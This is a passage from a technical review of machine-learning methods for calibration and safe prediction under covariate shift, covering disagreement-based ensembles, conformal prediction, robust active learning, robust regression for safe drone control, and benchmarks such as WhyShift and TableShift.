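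Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, pushes two heads apart by minimising their mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one head's answers from the other's. Maximising disagreement would be the wrong approach because it would favour a head that simply reversed the other's answers. Suppose the target has 25 pictures of each combination of animal and background. The animal rule and the background rule disagree on 50 of the 100 pictures, and their mutual information is zero. A head that reversed the animal rule's answers would disagree with it on all 100, but it would still rely on the animal, and the mutual information would be 1 bit. A worst-case adversary with no other restrictions would choose these reversed labels, whereas DivDis is designed to find plausible alternatives, which need not be the most damaging.

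A few target labels then determine which head to use. In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues requested labels for the 16 target images on which the heads disagreed most.

One experiment tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the source data, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land, while the target data contained all four combinations. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations was 82.4% for DivDis and 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two separately trained networks. Using target labels to pick the better member of the ensemble raised its accuracy to 36.0%. With only four target labels, DivDis also did better than two methods that retrained a network on 128 target labels.

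DivDis did less well on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0% with or without group labels for tuning. The best rival method reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% without them.

All these results measure accuracy after a person has supplied labels and the method has discarded the other heads. Lee and colleagues did not test whether disagreement between heads gives well-calibrated probabilities. Averaging two confident heads would give a fifty-fifty prediction wherever they disagree, which resembles the robust classifier's caution. But the heads could all agree and still be wrong, because the true rule may not be among them.

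Disagreement can also show whether a deployed model is facing a shift. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg et al., 2022) introduces Detectron, a test that trains an ensemble of classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the source and disagree with it on a small target sample. A flexible network can disagree on a few images even without a shift, so the test compares the disagreement rate on the target with the rate on a source sample of the same size. If the new classifiers can disagree with the model on two of ten fresh source images but eight of ten target images (invented numbers), the target probably differs in a way that matters for the model's predictions.

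Detectron detected shifts in images and tabular data better than earlier tests, most clearly when it had as few as ten target examples. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) still favoured it for samples of under 100, because it works best at that size and needs little tuning. The test needs no target labels, but it gives one result for a whole sample, so it doesn't indicate how confident the model should be about any particular image. High disagreement shows only that the model could be wrong.

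Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, used a similar search to bound a model's error. Since a model's error is its rate of disagreement with the true rule,

target error = source error + (target disagreement with the true rule − source disagreement with the true rule).

The true rule is unknown, so they train a second classifier, the critic, to make the difference in brackets as large as possible. If the critic's difference is at least as large as the true rule's, using it instead gives an upper bound on the target error, apart from sampling error. For example, if a model has a source error of 5% and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the source data and 30% of the target data, the target error is at most 5% + (30% − 2%) = 33%.

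Nobody can verify the condition without target labels, which is why the title includes the word "almost". The choice of critic matters for the same reason as the constraint set in Liu and Ziebart's game. A critic that is too flexible can disagree on nearly the whole target, which makes the bound useless, while one that is too simple may miss the true rule's disagreement. Rosenfeld and Garg found that their bound almost always held on standard benchmarks, while earlier estimates that were accurate on average often greatly underestimated the error.

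### Lowering confidence directly

In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) took a more direct approach, training a network on labelled source examples while penalising confidence on a second, unlabelled set. Hein and colleagues had done something similar with artificial inputs. To detect unfamiliar inputs, Choi and colleagues used a second set that mixed familiar and unfamiliar images like those the network would receive in use.

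It may seem that this would destroy confidence on the familiar images in the mixture too, but the labelled examples counteract the penalty. Suppose the second set comes from the target, P is the true labelling, the penalty has weight λ, there are K labels, and the network can represent any labelling. Minimising the combined log loss at each input gives

q(y|x) = [r(x) P(y|x) + λ/K] / [r(x) + λ].

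The prediction is a mixture of the true probabilities and a uniform guess, in proportions set by the density ratio. With two labels, a true probability of 95% and λ = 0.5, the network predicts 80% when the ratio is 1 and 57.5% when it is 0.1. Confidence minimisation therefore behaves much like the RBA classifier, though it does not estimate a ratio, and it has the same weakness. If the network can perfectly separate target images from source images, it learns to give a uniform prediction for every target image.

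Choi and colleagues found that the method detected unfamiliar images better than earlier methods on twelve pairs of datasets. It also did better on four datasets where the network could abstain under a shift. A network scores well on these tests by being less confident on unfamiliar or misclassified images than on others, which it can do without being calibrated.

### Ensembles and temperature scaling

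A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. If the networks disagree about an unfamiliar image, the average is less confident. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) compared ensembles with other methods on increasingly corrupted images. Every method's calibration got worse as the corruption increased, but ensembles generally worsened least. A temperature fitted on clean images calibrated predictions well on clean images but became less reliable as the shift grew.

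The Waterbirds result shows that an ensemble can fail when its networks all learn the same rule. Random variation in training produces only some of the rules that fit the source, and separately trained networks tend to learn the same easy one. If the background predicts the label perfectly in the source, they all rely on the background and agree on the wrong answer. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple task with three inputs. Separately trained models used a roughly equal mix of all three, while DivDis produced models that relied on different ones.

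*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends temperature scaling by using data from several populations. Differences in calibration between these populations give some indication of how calibration may change on a new one. This method avoids estimating a density ratio, but it requires data from several populations that differ in ways that resemble the next shift.

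### Conformal prediction with a budget for shift

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single probability. In the usual version, split conformal prediction, a trained network processes a calibration sample of labelled images. Suppose that for 90% of them, the network gives the true label a probability of at least 12%. For a new image, the method returns every label that the network gives a probability of at least 12%. If the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration sample, the set contains the true label about 90% of the time, however badly calibrated the network is.

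A shift breaks this guarantee. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calibrated prediction sets on 1,000 clean ImageNet images and tested them on corrupted ones. The sets contained the true label 87% of the time under the mildest of five levels of Gaussian noise, and 50% of the time under the most severe.

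Long and colleagues compared several methods that allow for a shift in advance. The user sets two limits. The first is how far an image's score (1 minus the probability of the true label) may move, and the second is the share of images exempt from the first limit, whose scores may change by any amount. The experiments used 0.002 and 2%. To cover sampling error in the calibration sample as well as the shift, one method takes the 95.4th percentile of the calibration scores instead of the 90th and then adds 0.002. Another adds a fixed margin of 0.02 for sampling error, as in Wasserstein DRO.

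The table gives results for mild motion blur over 200 random calibration samples. The third column is the share of calibration samples for which the sets contained the true label at least 90% of the time.

| Method | Average coverage | Samples reaching 90% | Median labels in set | Samples giving all 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for shift | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Shift budget only | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
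| Shift budget, higher percentile | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Shift budget, added margin | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

Coverage averaged 90.7% but was below 90% for about a quarter of calibration samples, and a user has only one sample. Using a higher percentile fixed this, but the sets then contained nearly three times as many labels. The added margin often made the sets useless. Scores can't exceed 1, so when the margin pushes the threshold past 1, the set includes every label, which is the conformal counterpart of a uniform prediction.

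The higher-percentile method reliably reached 90% at the two mildest levels of noise, blur and fog, but not at the most severe levels. A larger budget would have helped, but it would also have made the sets larger, and they would have grown quickly if the extra budget went into the first part.

Long and colleagues chose the budget so that the second method in the table would reach 90% coverage at the mildest level of corruption, which requires labelled corrupted images. The robust classifier adjusts its caution automatically using unlabelled target images, but the adjustment is only as good as its estimate of the density ratio. Conformal prediction needs no density ratio and works with any trained network, but the user has to know roughly how large the shift will be.

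It also applies one threshold to every image, so coverage can average 96% and still be much lower on the hardest images. The robust classifier's guarantee is similarly limited because it covers only the average loss. A direct comparison would need to test both methods on the same images. Wang and colleagues did not include ensembles or conformal sets in their calibration tests, and Long and colleagues did not test a classifier that uses density ratios.

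## Experiments with learners that choose their own data

A learner that picks which examples people label, or which actions a machine tries, creates its own covariate shift. The examples it has collected are the source data, and everything it still has to predict is the target data. If it picks using only the recorded inputs, the covariate shift assumption holds. The target inputs are also available, because the learner chooses from among them.

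### Uncertainty sampling

In pool-based active learning, the learner has a pool of unlabelled examples and requests one label at a time. The usual rule is uncertainty sampling, in which the learner requests the label of the example whose prediction has the highest entropy. The aim is to use fewer labels when each one is hard to obtain, for instance because it requires an invasive medical test.

The rule works badly if the entropies are wrong. Suppose an illness occurs only in patients whose level of some blood marker is between 30 and 70, and a biopsy is needed to confirm it. The learner has seen a healthy patient at 10 and an ill one at 50. It fits log-odds of 0.1 × (level − 30) and requests several biopsies of patients near 30. The table shows its predictions for two of the remaining patients. The density ratios are invented, and the scores are the same for both classifiers.

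| | Patient at 33 | Patient at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | 6 |
| Density ratio | 5 | 0.05 |
| Probability of illness, logistic regression | 57% | 99.8% |
| Entropy, logistic regression | 0.98 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Probability of illness, robust classifier | 82% | 57% |
| Entropy, robust classifier | 0.69 bits | 0.98 bits |

With logistic regression, the learner requests yet another biopsy near 30. The patient at 90 is healthy, and a biopsy there would refute the fitted line, but that patient is near the end of the queue. The RBA classifier multiplies each score by the density ratio, which puts the patient at 90 ahead of the one at 33. (A patient at exactly 30 is a fifty-fifty case for both classifiers, so the robust learner still spends some labels there.)

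The problem also arises when the model is adequate, unlike the straight line used for this illness. *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* (Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart, 2015) gives an example in which logistic regression could fit the full dataset with a fairly small loss. The learner's first label was from one class, and its second, which was noise, was from the other. The learner then placed a boundary between those two points and kept requesting labels along it.

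Importance weighting doesn't solve this, because the requested labels cluster in a small part of the pool. The second moment of the weights may then be huge or infinite, and Cortes and colleagues' bound requires it to be finite. Practitioners often label some randomly chosen examples first, or let the learner choose only from a small random subset of the pool, such as ten examples. Liu and colleagues object that both remedies work by making active learning more like random sampling, which gives up some of the advantage of active learning.

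### Shift-pessimistic active learning

Their own remedy keeps uncertainty sampling but changes the classifier. Before requesting each label, the learner estimates the density of the examples labelled so far and fits the RBA classifier. It then requests a label for the example whose prediction has the highest entropy under that classifier. The target distribution gives equal weight to every example in the dataset, labelled or not, so the density ratio is always finite where the classifier is fitted.

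The theoretical argument relies on the RBA classifier's guarantee that its entropy is an upper bound on its average loss. Requests that reduce the entropy therefore also reduce that bound.

This doesn't prove that uncertainty sampling reduces the entropy quickly, because the rule accounts for only the next label. The guarantee also has a gap, because Liu and colleagues set the slack using confidence intervals for the feature averages. Standard intervals assume independent examples, but here the learner chooses each example based on earlier labels.

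The experiments tested the method on four UCI datasets, using 80% of each as the pool and the rest for scoring. Log loss was measured after each of the first 20 labels and averaged over 30 random splits. The last column compares uncertainty sampling using logistic regression, with or without importance weights, against ordinary logistic regression trained on labels for randomly chosen examples.

| Dataset | Inputs | Examples | Task | Ordinary active learning |
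|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 150 | Setosa or another species | Worse than random for all 20 labels |
| Seed | 7 | 210 | Type 1 or another type | Worse than random for all 20 labels |
| Banknote | 4 | 1,372 | Class 0 or class 1 | Worse than random for the first 10 labels |
| E. coli | 8 | 336 | Cytoplasm or elsewhere | No high losses early on |

Uncertainty sampling with the robust classifier had a loss below 1 bit from the start on all four datasets. It did about as well as or better than every other method at every stage, and its results varied little between splits. It also made the fewest mistakes at almost every number of labels.

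Part of this advantage came from the robust classifier's predictions rather than from the choice of which examples to label. When both classifiers were trained on randomly chosen examples, the robust classifier generally had a lower loss than logistic regression. The robust learner did not do significantly better than random selection when it chose examples only by how poorly the labelled data covered them, so it also had to take account of what the classifier predicted for those examples.

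The E. coli dataset was the exception, much as Nursery had been in the first test of the RBA classifier. After 20 randomly chosen examples had been labeled, logistic regression had a lower loss than the robust classifier because the patterns it extrapolated held across the dataset.

The experiments compared the method with unmodified active learning. They did not include a random start or a small random pool, the two remedies practitioners already use, so it is unclear how much the method would add for someone who uses them. Liu and colleagues also had to set the penalties differently for the E. coli and Banknote datasets, where the estimated density ratios were extremely large or small.

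None of the datasets had more than eight input variables, and for Seed and E. coli that number was reduced before the densities were estimated. With a hundred shifted variables, the RBA classifier's predictions can be close to uniform for nearly the whole pool. The examples then have almost the same entropy, so uncertainty sampling has little basis for choosing among them.

### Robust regression

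A system that controls a machine usually has to predict quantities, such as the force of the wind on a drone, rather than labels. *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (Chen, Monfort, Liu and Ziebart, 2016) extended the worst-case method to predicting quantities.

No uniform distribution covers every possible number, so the modeller supplies a base distribution p₀(y|x) to take its place. This is usually a broad bell curve. The loss of a prediction p is now its log loss minus the log loss of the base distribution, and the adversary maximises

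−Σ_x t(x) ∫ q(y|x) log[q(y|x)/p₀(y|x)] dy

subject to the same constraints on source averages as before. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging, as for the RBA classifier, gives

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) exp(r(x) θ·f(x, y)).

This is the RBA formula multiplied by the base distribution. Where the source has no data, r(x) is zero, so the prediction equals the base distribution.

Suppose the features are y² and the products of y with some numbers that describe the input. If the base distribution is a bell curve, so is the prediction, with

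1/variance(x) = 1/variance₀ + 2a r(x)

mean(x) = variance(x) × [mean₀/variance₀ + 2a r(x) h(x)].

Here a is a fitted positive number and h(x) is the estimate from the source data alone. The predicted mean is a weighted average of h(x) and the base mean, and the weight on h(x) falls with the density ratio. For example, suppose the base distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, a = 0.5, and h(x) = 8.

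| Density ratio | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 7.9 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 10 |

Unlike in classification, the density ratio changes the best guess as well as the confidence.

The predictor could always choose the base distribution, which has a relative loss of zero. So if the source averages are exact, the optimal prediction's average loss on the target is never higher than the base distribution's, whichever allowed labelling is true. This guarantee helps little if the base distribution itself has a very high loss, as it does in the example if the true values are near 50, five standard deviations from the base mean. A broader base reduces that risk but makes predictions vaguer wherever data are scarce.

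*Robust Covariate Shift Regression* reports benefits from the robust method on several regression tasks. Researchers later used the method in control, where a bad prediction can cause a crash.

### Safe exploration in control

A drone close to the ground experiences aerodynamic forces that standard equations of motion describe poorly. To land fast, its controller has to learn those forces from data, but collecting the data means flying fast near the ground. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, treat past flights as the source and a proposed flight as the target. Their algorithm starts with a list of possible trajectories and repeats these steps:

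1. For each trajectory, predict the unknown force along the way, with a standard deviation at each point.
2. Multiply the largest standard deviation by a constant β, and treat the result as the largest possible error in the predicted force.
3. Work out how far that error could push the machine off course, and discard the trajectory if any such deviation would be unsafe.
4. Fly the most ambitious trajectory that remains, add the new data and retrain.

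The third step uses a theorem about the controller, which cancels the predicted force. If the prediction is never off by more than ε, the distance between the planned and actual paths shrinks exponentially towards a limit of γε, where γ depends on the machine's inertia and the controller's settings.

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks. In one, a pendulum in an unknown wind had to swing without exceeding an angle of 1.5. The candidate swings had amplitudes of up to 1. In the other, a drone descended from a height of 1.5 and had to touch down at a speed below 1. The simulated forces near the ground came from a neural network trained on real flight data. In both tasks, the algorithm began with gentle trajectories and moved on to more ambitious ones without leaving the safe region.

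Liu and colleagues also ran the drone task with Gaussian processes in place of robust regression. A Gaussian process predicts a quantity with an error bar that widens away from the data, at a rate that depends on a kernel the user chooses. The drone landed faster with robust regression than with Gaussian processes using either of two common kernels, though the paper shows the landing times only in a graph. They found the kernels hard to tune, especially for predicting a force in three dimensions, and they limit their claim to tasks where a good kernel is hard to specify.

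Robust regression requires a similar choice, in this case the width of the bumps used to estimate the densities. The densities were estimated by placing a small bump around each data point and adding the bumps up. Their width determines how quickly the density ratio falls as a machine leaves familiar states, and so how quickly the predictions become uncertain.

The safety guarantee is weaker than the algorithm's use of a "worst case" suggests. Liu and colleagues state an upper bound on the expected squared error over the target. It grows in proportion to the largest importance weight, so a trajectory close to past flights has a tighter bound. But the bound is hard to evaluate, and the algorithm instead uses β times the standard deviation, with β set to 0.5 for the pendulum and 1 for the drone. Even if the predicted bell curve were exactly right, the error at a single point would be within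 that limit only 38% of the time for the pendulum and 68% for the drone. Using the largest standard deviation along the trajectory adds some margin, which varies with the trajectory.

The proof of the bound also has a gap. One step replaces (y − ŷ)² with |y² − ŷ²|, where y is the true value and ŷ the prediction. This step fails when y and ŷ have opposite signs. For example, if y is 1 and ŷ is −1, the first expression is 4 and the second is 0.

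The algorithm has no data before the first run, so it relies on the base distribution. For the pendulum, this distribution had a variance of 0.5, so the algorithm assumed an error of at most 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.35 in the wind's torque. The safety of the first swing therefore depended on how well the modeller had guessed the wind's strength.

Another problem is that the density ratio makes the predicted uncertainty at a state depend on how long a flight spends there. Suppose two proposed flights pass through the same risky state, but one spends only a tenth as much of its time there. If each flight is its own target distribution, the density ratio at that state is ten times higher for the brief visit, and the predicted standard deviation can be about three times smaller, even though past flights contain the same evidence about that state in both cases. The rare group C had the same problem, but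 it matters more here because one brief moment can be enough for a crash.

### Planning within a risk limit

Several of the same researchers later used robust regression to plan trajectories without a fixed list of candidates. Nakka, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems*, require the machine to stay in the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε at every moment. The planner minimises a mixture of control effort and an exploration term that rewards visiting states where the predicted standard deviation is large. It therefore favours uncertain states, as in uncertainty sampling, but only along trajectories that meet the risk limit.

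To enforce the limit, Nakka and colleagues don't assume that the machine's position follows a bell curve. They guard against every distribution with the predicted mean and variance. For a flat wall, the predicted position then has to be at least

√((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations

from the wall. For a risk of 5% this is 4.4 standard deviations, while a bell curve would need only 1.6. If the safe region has four walls, the method divides the 5% equally among them, and each wall then requires 8.9.

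These margins are far wider than the half or one standard deviation in the earlier experiments, and they can make exploration impossible. If the standard deviation is half a metre, a robot must stay 2.2 metres from a wall to keep the risk of hitting it to 5%, so it would have no permitted path in a corridor four metres wide. The method assumes some path satisfies the constraints, and it starts with data from a controller already known to be safe, which should keep the first standard deviations small enough for planning.

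Nakka and colleagues applied the method to a model of a spacecraft robot that moves in two dimensions. They report that the method stayed safe more often than a planner that treated the predicted forces as exact. This is evidence for allowing for uncertainty when planning, but because the other planner used no uncertainty estimate, it doesn't show that robust regression estimates uncertainty better than a Gaussian process or an ensemble would.

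### Agents that defer or bound the probability of harm

Two theoretical proposals apply worst-case reasoning to agents in general environments. Both replace the constraint on feature averages with a Bayesian one, so the worst case ranges only over hypotheses that are still reasonably plausible given the data.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its models of the world by their posterior probability given the data so far. The agent takes models from the top of the ranking until their total probability reaches a set threshold, then judges each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. A higher threshold admits more models and makes the agent more cautious.

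Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. With enough pessimism, and under an assumption about its class of models, the agent is also unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if the designers haven't listed such events in advance. Unlike a KWIK learner, which has to abstain whenever its remaining hypotheses disagree by too much, this agent can act despite disagreement if even the worst prediction is acceptable.

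The proof assumes, as KWIK learning does, that the truth is among the hypotheses. It also requires a competent mentor, because any harm the mentor causes becomes a precedent. The agent is idealised and ignores limits on computing power.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a separate check that blocks an action if its probability of harm might be too high. The true probability of harm is unknown because the true theory of the world is unknown. But with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior probability, even if the agent chose which data to collect. When this holds, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability predicted by any theory whose posterior is at least δ times its prior.

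Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of at least 1% and δ is 5%. The check must then cover every theory with a posterior probability of at least 0.05%. If one of these gives an action a 30% chance of causing harm, the check must use 30% as the risk, even if all the others put it near zero. A theory with a probability of about 1 in 2,000 can therefore block a useful action. Lowering δ makes the guarantee more reliable but lets even less plausible theories block actions. The designers also need to know a lower limit on the true theory's prior probability and have some way to search for the theory above the threshold that predicts the highest risk.

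## Evidence from shifts that occur in practice

In practice, a model's accuracy can fall because the inputs have changed, because similar inputs now have different labels, or both. The worst-case guarantee covers only changes in the inputs, so its usefulness depends on how often the labels of similar inputs also change.

### Splitting a fall in accuracy

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for separating the two causes. In its main example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicts employment correctly for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the people whom the model already found hard to predict, or kinds of people who hardly occur in the West Virginia data. People with the same recorded characteristics may also have different chances of employment in the two states.

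The labels of the two populations can be compared only at inputs that both contain. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution u(x), proportional to s(x)t(x)/[s(x) + t(x)], which is high only where the source and target densities are both high. Write e_s(x) for the model's error rate at an input under the source labelling and e_t(x) for its error rate under the target labelling. The rise in error is the sum of three terms:

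- Σ [u(x) − s(x)] e_s(x), for a move towards inputs that were already difficult
- Σ u(x) [e_t(x) − e_s(x)], for changed labels
- Σ [t(x) − u(x)] e_t(x), for inputs that are rare or absent in the source.

The weights for these averages come from a classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. Unlike importance weights, they have an upper limit. The method needs enough labelled target examples to measure accuracy, but not necessarily enough to train a new model.

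The split is only approximate, as the two-group example shows. Suppose a model always predicts +1, and 80% of labels are +1 everywhere except in group B of the target, where 20% are. Accuracy falls from 80% to 32%. The changed labels cause the whole drop, because with the old labels the model would still be right 80% of the time. But B makes up only 35% of the shared distribution, so the second term is 21 points and the third is 27. If the labels change in A instead, accuracy falls by 12 points, the second term is 39 and the third is −27. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

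*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of label change is ill-defined when source and target don't cover the same inputs, and proposes a replacement that can be estimated from finite samples.

### How often the labels change

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to five tabular datasets, three from the US census and two from traffic records, and released the results as a benchmark called WhyShift. The first author, Jiashuo Liu, is not the Liu who developed the RBA classifier. The table shows the seven settings the paper examines most closely.

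| Task | Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Has public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
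| Has public health insurance | New York in 2010, New York in 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income of at least $50,000 | Mostly younger, mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last shift is artificial. Liu and colleagues created it because changed labels accounted for most of the loss in performance in nearly all the natural shifts they studied.

They chose these settings to cover a range of shifts, so the table doesn't show how common each kind is. A better guide is their count of 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In the main analysis, changed labels accounted for over half of the fall in 87% of these pairs, though the paper's introduction gives 80%. The count excludes pairs with smaller falls, so shifts that do little harm could still be mostly covariate shifts.

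Some evidence is more favourable to the assumption. Liu and colleagues also trained models on the largest demographic group in several standard datasets and tested them on the smallest. In Adult, for example, they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. The models did almost as well as ones fitted to the smaller group, so the relation between inputs and labels largely carried over. Covariate shift seems more plausible between groups in one place, or between years in one state, than between distant places.

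The August 2025 revision of the same paper, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), extended the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs. Changed labels were still the most common problem.

Other recent studies are harder to interpret. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight tasks from SALT, a collection of business sales records, around the time of the COVID-19 pandemic. It classified four shifts as mainly covariate shift and four as a mixture of covariate shift and changed labels. The evidence it lists for changed labels is a change in accuracy, and accuracy rose in all four mixed cases, once by 63 points. But a change in accuracy can't establish that the labelling changed, since accuracy can rise simply because the target contains more examples of the most common label, as the paper notes.

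An average can also hide the people a shift affects most. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a similar two-way split and then searches for subgroups with a large loss of performance. An expert has to choose beforehand the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth reporting.

All these studies use tabular data. Liu and colleagues expect labels to change less often for images and text, because a picture or a sentence usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. They didn't test this conjecture.

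### When a missing variable breaks the guarantee

Liu and colleagues suspect that labels change in tabular data mainly because the tables omit relevant variables. From California to Puerto Rico, labels changed most for college-educated people in jobs such as management and education. These jobs tend to depend on communication, and the income data didn't record how well people spoke English. When Liu and colleagues added this variable from the original census survey, the fall in accuracy shrank from about 10 points to 2.

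A simplified example with invented numbers shows what this means for a worst-case predictor. Suppose that 80% of graduates who are fluent in English have a high income, compared with 30% of other graduates, in both the source and the target. In the source, 95% of graduates are fluent, but in the target only 20% are. If the data don't record fluency, they show only that 77.5% of source graduates and 40% of target graduates have a high income.

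For graduates alone, with the label as the only feature, every labelling in the constraint set must average 77.5%, so the true target labelling lies outside the set. Without fluency, source and target graduates are indistinguishable, so the density ratio is 1 and the robust classifier predicts 77.5%, as an ordinary classifier would.

| Recorded inputs | Robust prediction | Promised loss (bits) | Actual target loss (bits) |
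|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency not recorded | 77.5% for all | 0.77 | 1.44 |
| Fluency recorded | 79% if fluent, 50% if not | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the first row, the classifier does worse than a fifty-fifty guess, and neither the source labels nor the target inputs reveal this. If fluency is recorded, the constraint set again contains the true labelling, so the guarantee holds again. With enough data, a separate feature for each group would lower the loss further, to 0.85 bits.

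Recording more variables makes the covariate shift assumption more plausible, but it also makes density ratios more extreme and predictions more cautious. The ratio for graduates who aren't fluent is already 0.0625.

Which variable helps also depends on the target. Adding English proficiency did not significantly improve the California model's predictions in South Dakota. Liu and colleagues found that labelled examples from the target also helped, especially those from the region of inputs where the relationship between inputs and labels had changed most. Adding 250 labelled examples from that region improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random from Puerto Rico.

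### Robust methods against ordinary training

WhyShift compares 22 methods, including five versions of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The DRO methods did well in three of the seven settings and poorly in the others. Ensembles of decision trees were competitive in six, but their accuracy fell about as much from source to target as other methods' accuracy did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the trees did better on the target simply because they fitted the source better.

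This comparison put DRO at a disadvantage because the DRO methods used neural networks, while many competitors used decision trees, which tend to do better on tabular data. The 2025 revision examined 45 methods and 90,000 configurations and again found robust methods no better than ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues report that the type of model and how its settings were chosen mattered more than the size or shape of the adversary's set.

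Choosing the settings is difficult here too, because source accuracy predicts target accuracy poorly when labels change. Across all methods and settings, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy for the artificial age shift, but only 19% for the move from California to Puerto Rico and 4% for accidents in California and Oregon. Choosing settings using labelled target data substantially improved both DRO and tree ensembles.

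TableShift, another benchmark, has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in areas such as finance, education and healthcare. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found that robust methods can narrow the gap between source and target accuracy, but that they also lower accuracy on the source. A narrower gap therefore does not prove that predictions on the target are better. The gap was also closely related to how much the proportions of the labels changed between source and target.

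The evidence from images is similar. WILDS is a collection of datasets with natural shifts. One of them, FMoW, contains satellite pictures from different places and years, and the task is to predict how people use the land or buildings in them. Cai and colleagues found that DANN did no better than ordinary training on this dataset. DANN trains a network's features so that source and target pictures are hard for a second network to tell apart. That second network is an adversary, but it learns to distinguish the two sets of pictures rather than to choose labels.

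*When Shift Happens* (2026) attributes the strength of ordinary training to hidden confounding, meaning unrecorded variables that affect both inputs and labels. Methods that discard every input without a causal effect on the label can lose information about those variables. In the graduate example, the language of a household's television subscription probably has no effect on income, but it could indicate fluency.

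Knowing something about the shift can change which method performs better. Li and colleagues simulated a company that stocks several locations before demand rises. When early orders were cheap and planners greatly underestimated the rise, a robust method that sets an acceptable level of loss had lower total costs than DRO. This advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and DRO had lower costs when planners overestimated the rise.

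These comparisons don't show how well the RBA classifier would do. WhyShift didn't include that classifier, and the DRO methods it tested let the adversary reweight examples but not choose labels for the target inputs. The benchmark also scores only the predicted labels, so a classifier that became suitably uncertain in Puerto Rico would not score higher for it.

### Separating changed inputs from disputed labels

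One reply to changed labels is to include more than one labelling from the start. Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, ask the user to list several input distributions, called environments, and several labellings, called labellers. The environments might be hospitals and the labellers doctors who read the same scans differently. Each pair is a possible world, and the adversary can choose any mixture of these worlds. (A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions that someone considers possible.)

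The average loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the losses in the separate worlds, so a single world is always among the worst cases. Training therefore amounts to finding the classifier h that minimises

max over environments i and labellers j of loss(h, i, j).

The user has to choose the list instead of the radius that ordinary DRO requires. The list can include labellings that contradict the source averages, which Liu and Ziebart's constraints would forbid. But many labellings that their adversary could use are excluded because nobody listed them.

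Venkatesh and colleagues measure the size of the set by its diameter, the largest total variation distance between two of its members. The diameter depends on how far the environments differ and how often the labellers disagree, and these two factors interact. Suppose two people label the frames from the pedestrian example, agree on every daylight frame and disagree on 40% of night frames. In the source, where 5% of frames are night frames, they disagree on 2% of all frames. In the target, where half are night frames, they disagree on 20%, so a team that measured disagreement only in the source would badly underestimate it in the target. Venkatesh and colleagues call this a gating effect, because the environment determines how much of the disagreement is visible.

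If the inputs stay the same, the diameter is the highest disagreement rate between any two consistent labellers. With ten labellers, about 375 examples are enough to estimate the diameter to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. More data make the estimate more precise but don't reduce the disagreement. Venkatesh and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no learner can guarantee an excess error below half the diameter.

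The bound for a new environment is less useful. It adds the whole diameter to the error, so in the pedestrian example it would allow the error to rise by at least 45 percentage points even if the labellers agreed on everything. The error of a detector that was right about both kinds of frame would not rise at all.

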